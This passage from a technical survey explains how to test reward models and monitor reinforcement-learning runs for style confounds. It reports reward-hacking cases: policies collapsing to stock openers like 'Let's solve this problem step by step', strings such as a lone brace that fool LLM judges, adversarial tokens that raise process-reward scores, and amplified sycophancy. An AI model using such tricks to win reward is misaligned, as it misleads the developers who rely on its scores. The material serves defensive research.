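Ravuru and Srivastava also ran those two stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses for testing reward models. They had no reward model to examine, so the results describe only the data.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Odds ratio |
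|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 195 | Short bulleted list (chosen) | 4.35 |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words (rejected) | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language (chosen) | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "Step by step" (chosen) | 3.75 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown headings (chosen) | 2.83 |
| Precise IF | 0 | None | – |

The mathematics result closely resembles the suspected confound in Countdown. Half the responses containing "step by step" were chosen, and the odds ratio implies that only about 21 per cent of the others were. A longer phrase, "let me help you solve this step by step", had an odds ratio of 22.7. UNMASK accepts patterns that match as few as five examples, and the published tables give no counts, so the larger ratio may come from only a few responses. Even so, a reward model that gives higher scores to responses containing "step by step" would gain accuracy on this subset, so a good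 score there is weak evidence that the model has learned mathematics.

A person still has to judge which patterns are confounds. Apologies often accompany refusals, for example, and a refusal may be the right response to a safety prompt. In the Ties subset, the names of the Hogwarts houses predicted the chosen response. Ravuru and Srivastava call this noise from a single topic, but the houses may have been the correct answer to one of the questions.

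In Precise IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, none of 95 candidates survived. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the subset may have no surface signal, or one that their patterns cannot express. For example, if some prompts demand short answers and others long ones, length could decide every comparison without favouring either direction overall. The subset may also be too small to detect a modest association.

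### Hidden features and weak associations

UNMASK can only find features that a line of code can express, so it misses features like a confident tone or a vague argument. Movva and colleagues' method can find some of the features UNMASK misses. It converts both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and trains a small network to describe the difference between the two embeddings using a few of 32 learned features. A language model then puts each feature into words. In one dataset, the method found that people preferred answers with an optimistic framing that left out criticism.

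Learning these features requires no preference labels, so a developer can see which styles vary between responses before paying annotators. None of the methods here can test the effect of a style that does not vary. If every response in a dataset numbers its steps, the data contain no comparison between numbered and unnumbered answers. The style-only baseline will show no association between numbering and preference, and the reward model will have to extrapolate when it scores an unnumbered answer.

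A feature may matter even if the check finds only a slight preference for it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' count, annotators favoured jargon only 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data, using pairs that differed mainly in jargon. On average, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs.

Their result for lists may not show that the models exaggerated the annotators' preference. The models they tested preferred list formatting 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for the annotators in the training data. But the training pairs differed in many ways, while the test pairs differed mainly in layout, and even a tiny weight on lists decides between two responses when nothing else separates them. The human judges also mostly favoured the lists in the test pairs.

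A policy in training can exploit a small weight in the same way, because it can change its style without changing the rest of the answer. Suppose a tenth of its responses use a given style and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the weight of 0.64 for lists would raise that share to 99 per cent. Even the weight of 0.18 for jargon would raise it to 39 per cent, so no level of association in the data is safe in itself.

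## Testing a fitted reward model before training a policy on it

A developer who has checked the training data knows which styles a reward model might favour, but not how strongly the fitted model favours them. The developer can test this directly by changing the style of a response, leaving everything else the same and scoring it again.

### The two-by-two test

For each problem, the test uses a correct solution and a wrong one, each in a plain and a styled version. The scores below are invented averages over many problems, for a reward model that outputs a probability of correctness.

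| | Plain | Styled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| **Wrong** | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Difference** | 0.60 | 0.35 | |

The style effect is the average gain from adding the style, (0.15 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.275. The correctness effect is the average gain from being correct, (0.60 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.475.

The style adds much more to a wrong solution's score than to a correct one's, which these averages don't show. Most of this difference comes from measuring the score as a probability, because a probability of 0.80 can rise by at most 0.20. In log-odds, the style adds 1.79 to the scores of wrong solutions and 1.56 to those of correct ones. The developer should report the effect on the scale used for the policy's reward, which in Countdown was the probability.

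If the style consists of stock phrases, a script can insert or delete them without changing any numbers. Yeung and Ramaswamy could have used such a script to insert phrases into wrong Countdown rollouts, but they did not run this test. Changing a more diffuse style, such as a confident tone, requires a language model to rewrite the text.

The wrong solutions should preferably be the policy's own mistakes. Wrong solutions made by changing one digit of a correct solution usually contain a contradiction in the working, which may be easier for a reward model to detect than a natural error.

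### Wrong and styled against correct and plain

The most important comparison is between wrong solutions with the style and correct solutions without it, because these are the only pairs where preferring the style conflicts with preferring correctness. Such pairs are uncommon in a test set where the style predicts correctness, so a reward model can do well on the test set and still get most of them wrong.

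In the example, the correct plain solution scores 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 higher than the wrong styled one. This difference always equals the correctness effect minus the style effect. If it were negative, a policy could get more reward by replacing correct plain answers with wrong styled ones.

The correct solution can score higher on average and still score lower on many problems. If its lead were roughly normally distributed across problems with a standard deviation of 0.25, the wrong solution would score higher on about 21 per cent of them. The developer should therefore report the share of problems where the wrong solution scores higher, as well as the average lead.

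The style can still do harm when the lead is positive. Suppose the policy cannot yet solve a problem and writes four wrong answers, one of them styled. Under RLOO, the styled answer has an advantage of 0.40 and the others have −0.13 each, so training reinforces the style. Once every response has it, a correct answer scores only 0.35 higher than a wrong one, down from 0.60.

### Errors in counterfactual edits

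A language model asked to change only the style of a response often changes other things too. It may leave traces of its own style, such as corrected spelling or a tidier layout, or alter the content. For example, a model asked to set out incorrect working for 17 × 6 "step by step" could change the line 7 × 6 = 52 to 7 × 6 = 42.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the first problem by testing whether beginning a film review with a vowel affects its score from the reward model FsfairX, which it should not. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. But GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, which raised the score of one review full of errors from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers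 the score by two points.

Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original property, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. The second rewrite of the same review began with a vowel again, kept the corrected spelling and scored −5.6. The estimated effect was therefore zero, as it should be. Applied to style, the method gives:

effect for a styled response y = r(Re(Re(y, plain), styled)) − r(Re(y, plain))

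effect for a plain response y = r(Re(y, styled)) − r(Re(Re(y, styled), plain))

where Re(y, plain) is the rewriter's plain version of y, and r is the reward model's score. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, this estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites moved further from it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

They also applied the method to several leading reward models and estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses gives. They propose that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Singhal and colleagues, whose policies gained much of their reward by writing longer responses. However, the two groups tested different reward models, and the policies' longer responses may also have differed in other ways.

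Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the response has the property under test.

The second assumption can fail when the rewriter corrects arithmetic. In the invented example, suppose the rewriter adds the style to a wrong plain solution and also corrects it. The score rises from 0.20 to 0.95, so a single rewrite gives a style effect of 0.75. Rewriting the solution back to plain form keeps the correction and lowers the score to 0.80, so the double rewrite gives an effect of 0.15. The true effect for a wrong solution is 0.40. The double rewrite removes the correction's contribution to the score difference, but it measures the style's effect on a correct solution instead of a wrong one.

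The developer therefore needs a separate check for altered content. They can run the verifier on every rewrite, use a script to compare the rewrite's numbers and equations with those in the original, and discard any rewrite that changed them. They should report how many rewrites they discarded, since the remaining solutions may be the ones that were easier to edit.

### Removing or replacing the question

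Reward models can also rely too heavily on features other than style. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward models check a solution against the problem it is meant to solve. They tested two process reward models from the Skywork family and two models based on Llama 3.1, one trained on outcomes and one on steps.

Some tests removed the question, paired the solution with a different question, or replaced the question's numbers with random ones. Others removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. For the smaller Skywork model, removing the question generally shifted the scores least, and keeping only the final answer shifted them most. On GSM8K, random numbers in the question caused larger shifts than a different question did.

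They also used the altered inputs for best-of-n selection. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with n = 16 for the Skywork models and n = 8 for the others. The two families selected among answers from different policies, so their accuracies are not comparable with each other.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, outcome | Llama, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
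| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

When the reward models scored solutions without the question, selection still achieved between 71 and 93 per cent of its original accuracy gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question.

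The evidence supports a weaker claim. A solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so a reward model can check much of the arithmetic without seeing the question. A mismatched question eliminated the Llama models' gain and at least half of the Skywork models' gain, so the models clearly used the question when they had one. None of the tests varied style while holding content fixed.

Wrong solutions with no internal errors are useful in the two-by-two test. For example, 17 × 6 could be answered with "10 × 9 = 90, 7 × 9 = 63. 153." Every step is correct, but the solution is for 17 × 9. A reward model that checks only whether the working is consistent would give it a high score.

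### Openers accepted as correct answers

In the extreme case, a wrong styled solution contains only the style. Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The reward came from a judge, a language model that read the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

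They then tested ten such strings on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted a string, both averaged over all strings and benchmarks and for the combination of string and benchmark with the highest percentage.

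| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

GPT-4o's worst case was the "step by step" sentence on GSM8K. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these failures. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the strings two-thirds of the time, yet it was right on 94.3 per cent of VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer.

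Not all of these errors come from a preference for reasoning style. Claude 4 Sonnet's worst case was a blank space. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on GSM8K from 87.6 per cent to zero. One possible explanation is that a judge given the question solves it, compares its own answer with the reference and largely ignores the response. An opener would then be rewarded even if the judge had no preference for its wording. The effect was less consistent outside mathematics, where removing the question cut the same judge's average from 51.4 to 4.9 per cent on the Multi-subject RLVR benchmark, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on NaturalReasoning.

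Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was not a reliable defence. It raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

Training was more effective. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled all these sentences as wrong, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them together with 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge accepted the ten strings 0.1 per cent of the time on average, although none of the strings were among the added examples. But most of the improvement seems to have come from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone averaged 1.1 per cent. The added sentences made more difference to the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

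Newer judges resist the best-known openers, but they can still accept other strings that contain no solution. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a later test on 471 problems, in which Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" 1.5 per cent of the time, "True" 0.4 per cent of the time, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" 3.2 per cent of the time, but a single opening brace, "{", 84.7 per cent of the time. The problems and prompts differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so the rates are not directly comparable. The result for the brace is still reason enough to test each new judge on a wide range of strings, including ones that no earlier judge accepted.

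### Finding unlisted preferences with RewardExplainer

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what to vary. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose the candidates. It reads two responses to the same prompt, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and describes behaviours that might account for the difference. The training has four steps:

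1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several behaviours for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.
4. The explainer trains on these results, with the behaviours that passed as preferred outputs and the same number of failures as rejected ones.

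Unlike RATE, step 3 compares rewrites with originals. Requiring both edits to succeed still gives some protection against the rewriter's side effects. Suppose a behaviour is worth m points and the side effects add c points to every rewrite. Adding the behaviour changes the score by m + c, and removing it changes the score by c − m. Both edits succeed only if m is larger than the absolute value of c. A constant side effect can therefore hide a small preference but cannot create a false one. Side effects that vary between rewrites can create a false preference, because any change in the right direction counts, however small.

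With FsfairX as the reward model, 48 per cent of the best explainer's proposals passed both edits, compared with 32 per cent before step 4 and 36 per cent for GPT-4o without training. More than half of the proposals failed, so they are best seen as candidates for a two-by-two test.

In one published example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave 4.8 to a response that worked through numbered steps to v = 24, and 2.4 to one that simply stated v = 4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the explanation from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. These edits changed the amount of working as well as the phrasing, so they do not isolate the effect of reasoning style, but they show that the appearance of a method can raise a wrong answer's score considerably.

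To find biases in RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues took 50 pairs and kept the behaviours that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human judges. A language model then merged and filtered them into six:

- **Verbosity padding:** repeating the same content at greater length.
- **Polished prestige style:** using formal or technical wording to seem more expert.
- **Contextual mirroring:** restating details that the user has already given.
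- **Scope broadening:** adding related topics that the user did not ask about.
- **Assertive decisiveness:** using firmer wording than the content justifies.
- **Credibility through quantified uncertainty:** adding precise confidence figures or ranges.

The last two items on the list seem to conflict, though a reward model could score firm wording higher in some contexts and careful figures higher in others. The list also comes from a small sample, because only pairs with a disagreement could contribute to it.

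They then tried to remove the biases they had found in three reward models. They used GPT-4o to insert each behaviour into rejected responses from an existing preference dataset, and left the preferred responses unchanged. After filtering, they had 528 to 811 new pairs per reward model. They fine-tuned each model on these and an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The table gives overall and style-category accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models resist superficially attractive responses.

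| Reward model | All: original | All: ordinary pairs | All: targeted pairs | Style: original | Style: ordinary pairs | Style: targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

The targeted pairs improved the overall result for every model, but ordinary pairs alone produced at least 60 per cent of each improvement. In the style category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three models. Their advantage was clearer on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where they beat ordinary pairs by 5.3 points for FsfairX, 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.3 for Skywork. General accuracy on JudgeBench changed by less than two points.

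He and colleagues tested the corrected models only on fixed sets of responses and do not report training a policy on any of them.

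## Trial optimisation and monitoring during training

A reward model can pass every test on fixed responses and still mislead a policy, because the policy will write responses that the tests did not contain. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on prompts from a different source, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged when they supplied the reward for PPO. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes more generally that a reward model should be judged by the true reward of the policy trained with it, and not only by its errors on reference data.

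Before the main training run, a developer can optimise a little against the reward model and verify the result to estimate how much the policy will exploit structural confounds. Forecasting from existing rollouts takes the least compute, best-of-n selection takes more, and a short reinforcement-learning run takes the most.

### Forecasting the first drift

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exponential formula for the optimal policy, given earlier, to work out how much more common any feature becomes:

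change in share = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / mean of exp(r / β)

Here g is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it, and the covariance and the mean are taken over the untrained policy's responses to one prompt. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so its formulas look different.) When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the formula simplifies to

change in share ≈ s(1 − s) · (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it) / β

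where s is the feature's starting share. The numerator is the covariance between the feature and the reward. The developer can compute it once for the style and once for correctness, and see which of the two will grow faster at first.

In the two-by-two example used earlier, a correct solution scored 0.80 in plain form and 0.95 in styled form, and a wrong one scored 0.20 and 0.60. Suppose half of the policy's correct responses and half of its wrong ones have the style.

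| | Problem solved 50% of the time | Problem solved 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of style with reward | 0.069 | 0.097 |
| Covariance of correctness with reward | 0.119 | 0.023 |

With the same reward model, correctness grows faster than style on the easier problem, but style grows about four times as fast as correctness on the harder one. A reward model can therefore look safe on problems of medium difficulty but reinforce mainly style on hard ones, so the developer should make a separate forecast for each level of difficulty.

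Shapira and colleagues tested the forecast on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the forecast for selection but is weaker evidence about training, because they had only one policy trained with PPO and reported its sycophancy for all the questions together.

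The simplified formula can give the wrong sign when optimisation is strong. Suppose every plain response scores 0, while styled responses score −0.1 except for one in a thousand, which scores 3. The style's average reward is lower, so the simplified formula predicts a decline. The full formula also predicts a decline at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 the rare high-scoring responses outweigh the rest and the style becomes more common. A developer who knows the planned β should use the full formula, though a sample of a few hundred rollouts could easily include none of these rare responses.

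The covariance also changes as the policy changes. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, as optimisation increases, a feature's rate of growth at each point depends on its covariance with the score under the current distribution. A forecast from the untrained policy therefore covers only the start of training, and the developer has to recompute it from later checkpoints.

In Countdown, the forecast for the probe would probably have been positive. Within problems, the probe ranked correct rollouts above wrong ones 93 per cent of the time at the outcome checkpoint, so its covariance with correctness was clearly positive. Run A's verifier score initially matched this forecast, rising by one point in the first 20 steps before it fell. Run B is harder to reconcile with the theory, since its verifier score dropped 11 points over the same steps. Yeung and Ramaswamy report that probes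 transfer between the two checkpoints with an AUROC of at least 0.95, although the one transfer they describe in detail goes from the supervised checkpoint to the outcome checkpoint. If the reverse transfer works about as well, the forecast for run B had the wrong sign from the start. A likely reason is that the formula treats every response as separately adjustable, whereas a real update changes many responses at once. A negative forecast is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but a positive one is only weak evidence in its favour.

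### Best-of-n as a trial

Best-of-n selection becomes a trial when the developer verifies the response it picks for each prompt. The usual measure of how far selection moves the output from the original policy is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this. For example, if a policy has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long solutions the formula is close to exact if n is modest, because a policy is very unlikely to write the same text twice.

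The second row of this table shows how common a style can become if it starts in 1 per cent of responses and the reward model always prefers it.

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on KL | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 |
| Share of selected responses with the style | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

A trial with n = 16 therefore reveals little about a policy that uses the style every time. More generally, best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

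The Countdown probe passed this trial easily. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used it to choose among 16 rollouts per problem, accuracy rose 12.1 points, from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. When they trained the same checkpoint with the probe as the reward, accuracy fell by 31 points. Their tests of the probe as a selector showed no sign of this collapse. Those tests cost about $30 in computing time in total, roughly a sixth of the cost of the two reward runs and their evaluations.

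Yeung and Ramaswamy report final KL divergences of 0.37 in run A and 0.54 in run B but do not specify whether these are totals per response. If they are, both failed policies moved less from their starting points than best-of-16 can, and the direction of movement mattered far more than the distance. KL figures in any log should be labelled as per response or per token.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one when a policy trains on its scores. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas policy-gradient training also depends on the size of the differences between them.

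Best-of-n is still worth running, because a reward model that fails it is unlikely to work as a training reward. The developer should try several values of n, drawing each group from a single large pool of rollouts per prompt. The warning sign is verified accuracy that levels off or falls as n grows while the proxy score keeps rising. It also helps to compare how often the style appears in the selected responses and in the whole pool.

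### A short reinforcement-learning run

The developer can only find out what the policy learns from the reward by training it. A trial run should use the planned algorithm, prompts, KL coefficient and reward scale, and the developer should verify a sample of rollouts at several points during training.

A trial that is too short can miss a later decline in performance. Run A in Countdown would have looked like a modest success after 20 steps, but by step 60 the verifier's score was 19 points below its starting value. A trial should therefore run until the proxy score stops climbing or reaches the level expected in the main run, rather than for a fixed number of steps.

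The result of a trial with one training recipe may not hold for another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied policies that exploited loopholes in programming tasks across 325 training runs. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited a loophole. A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. For the same starting policy, the onset shifted with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. It also varied between repeated runs of one recipe, so the absence of hacking in a single trial could be due to chance.

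Small trials can help predict the behaviour of larger runs. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset of the exploit for eight unseen recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the target recipe. However, the simulator requires reference runs in which the exploit occurs and a detector that can recognise it in each rollout, and neither exists for a stylistic confound that nobody has identified yet.

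If an exact verifier is available, the developer should repeat the trial with the verifier as the reward. This shows whether a fall in accuracy comes from the proxy or from another part of the training setup, such as too high a learning rate.

### Process reward models in "Reward Under Attack"

*Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, reports the fullest published sequence of such tests, applying increasing pressure to process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families. The score for a whole solution was the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest score of any step for Qwen, because the Qwen model is meant to find the first error.

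The researchers first had GPT-4o edit existing solutions and check that each edit had the intended effect. They inspected the edits that changed the score by a large amount. The table gives the average change in score for each 7B model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
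| Reordered within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style changes had almost no effect, so a developer who stopped here would conclude that neither model has a problem with style. The models responded less consistently to errors. Skywork, for example, barely penalised an invented assumption.

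The results for mismatched questions are inconsistent and need correcting. The paper's text and one of its figures describe Skywork's score as typically falling by about 0.8 and Qwen's as hardly changing. But the averages in the table are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen, which makes Qwen's drop the larger one. With a reported standard deviation of 0.25, Skywork's average cannot come from a distribution concentrated near −0.8. The paper therefore does not establish which model better detects that a solution belongs to another question. The inconsistency does not affect the results on style.

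Next, Tiwari and colleagues used the reward model's gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. Adding a string of 100 tokens to eight failed solutions from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition raised the average score of Skywork's 1.5B model from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". The same method raised the 7B Skywork model's score only from 0.320 to 0.377 and lowered Qwen's.

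Finally, they trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using the process reward model as the only source of reward. In the Skywork run, which used the 1.5B model, the reward passed 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. In the Qwen run, the policy's output collapsed to the same sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a reward model that checks only for errors gives it the maximum reward.

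The paper's abstract combines figures from these two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent. The reward above 0.9 came from the Qwen run, where accuracy was zero, and the accuracy of up to 4 per cent came from the Skywork run.

The policy had very little accuracy to lose, since 3 to 4 per cent on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME is about one problem. When almost no rollouts are correct, the covariance of correctness with any reward is close to zero, and the forecast above predicts that nearly all the early learning will concern other features. No run used an exact verifier as the reward, so the experiment cannot show how much a 1.5B policy could have learned from these problems under a perfect reward. It does show that these reward models give high rewards to wrong answers. Countdown is much better evidence that a proxy can destroy an ability the policy already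 has.

### The rephrasing test

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, to find out how much of the Skywork run's reward came from style.

| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. The paper attributes that 43 per cent to style.

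Trial optimisation is useful because it addresses a question that earlier tests on fixed responses could not. In those tests, rephrasing solutions lowered their Skywork scores by an average of 0.02. After training, it lowered them by 0.169, more than eight times as much. The policy may have found wordings that the reward model scores unusually highly and that ordinary solutions rarely contain. But the earlier tests used the 7B Skywork model and the training run used the 1.5B model, which was far more vulnerable to adversarial tokens, so the larger drop could be due to the change of model. Repeating the earlier tests on the 1.5B model would show whether it is.

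The 43 per cent also lacks a control. The paper does not show what rephrasing does to the solutions that the policy wrote before training. If it lowers any solution's score a little, some of the 0.169 has nothing to do with what the policy learned. The corrected share is

style share = [(T − T′) − (B − B′)] / (T − B)

where B and T are the mean rewards before and after training, and B′ and T′ are the same after rephrasing. If rephrasing costs the untrained policy's solutions 0.02, the share falls to 38 per cent. If it costs them 0.05, the share is 30 per cent.

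The paper calls the remaining 57 per cent a content component, but it cannot be a reward for correct content, since accuracy stayed near zero on the training problems. Some of it may also be a reward for style, because rephrasing a solution usually preserves its length, numbered steps and apparent thoroughness. The test therefore measures only the reward that depends on exact wording. A developer who repeats the test should rephrase both sets of solutions, confirm that the equations and final answers are unchanged, and try a second kind of edit that also removes the layout.

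### How many rollouts to verify

A successful trial does not make monitoring unnecessary, because the main run lasts longer and moves the policy further. The developer needs a sample of verified rollouts from each checkpoint, on prompts that the policy does not train on. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of independent rollouts. The table assumes an accuracy near 50 per cent. Its last column is twice the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, which is a reasonable minimum for taking a drop seriously.

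| Verified rollouts per checkpoint | Standard error (points) | Smallest clear drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 5 |

Two hundred rollouts is a practical sample when people have to check the answers. A sample of that size will detect a collapse like those in Countdown but not a slow decline of a few points. The rollouts should come from 200 different prompts so that they count as independent. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint usually makes the comparison more precise. With an exact verifier, the developer can check every rollout instead of a sample.

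### What to log

Monitoring should track at least the proxy score and verified accuracy. It should also measure decoupling by tracking how often each style appears among correct and wrong answers and how well the proxy ranks answers to the same prompt. The covariances of style and correctness with the reward can be computed from the same rollouts and used to update the forecast at each checkpoint. Counting distinct opening sentences would have revealed the collapse of the Qwen run early. The rate of each type of formatting failure should also be logged separately.

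The tool-writing policy in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* illustrates the last point. In an early version of the system, Tam, Lin and colleagues trained the policy to write a Python function and a schema, a structured description that tells other models how to call the function. A program checked that the name and parameters in the schema matched the code. The tool then had to help another model answer test questions, and a language model judged its quality.

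| Step | Reward from format and test questions | Share of tools failing the format check | Share with the wrong function name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 34.9% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.12 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 1.64 | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| 7 | 1.40 | 28.6% | 14.1% |

Tam and colleagues say the wrong names came from the spread of helper functions. This style had accompanied good results on the test questions in steps 3 to 5, before it broke the format. They give no figures for the link between helper functions and reward, so this part of their account rests on their reading of the rollouts.

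Just after step 5, they had also replaced the model that answered the test questions. This could not have taught the policy to misname functions, because the policy wrote the step 6 tools before it received any reward based on the new model. The tools that passed the format check also did nearly as well as before, with 5.26 of 8 test questions answered correctly compared with 5.44.

A fault in the judge may have contributed. It only halved its score when the named function was missing, whereas the program treated this as a complete failure. Tam and colleagues calculate that a tool without the function could still earn a positive reward from the judge. But they write elsewhere that tools failing the format check never reached the judge, in which case the halved score cannot have mattered. The judge could still have encouraged the style by giving high scores to multi-function code that passed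 the check.

They recommend logging each type of format failure separately and raising an alert when more than 10 per cent of tools fail. In their run, this alert would have gone off in the first two steps, while the policy was still learning the format, and again at step 6. It would have given no early warning of the failures at step 6, because failure rates were close to their lowest at step 5. The number of helper functions per tool might have given one, since the policy was already writing more of them. A log therefore also needs to include the styles that accompany high reward, even while they seem beneficial.

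### When to stop

The developer should write down the stopping rules before training begins, so that a rising reward doesn't influence them. If verified accuracy falls more than two standard errors below that of an earlier checkpoint, that is a reason to pause and verify a fresh sample. The fresh sample is needed because a long run involves many comparisons, and with 20 independent checks, chance alone would produce at least one such drop about a third of the time. If the fresh sample confirms the drop, the run should end.

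It is also worth pausing training to read rollouts and repeat the rephrasing test when the proxy score climbs over several checkpoints while accuracy stays flat, when one style approaches 100 per cent of responses, or when a failure rate that had settled near zero jumps.

These rules would have worked reasonably well on the Countdown logs with 200 verified rollouts every 20 steps. In run B, the verifier's score was more than two standard errors below its starting value by step 20. In run A, the verifier's score had dropped only four points at step 40, too little to detect with a sample of that size, but the probe's score had risen 24 points with no gain in accuracy, which was enough for a pause. By step 60, the drop in the verifier's score was about four standard errors.

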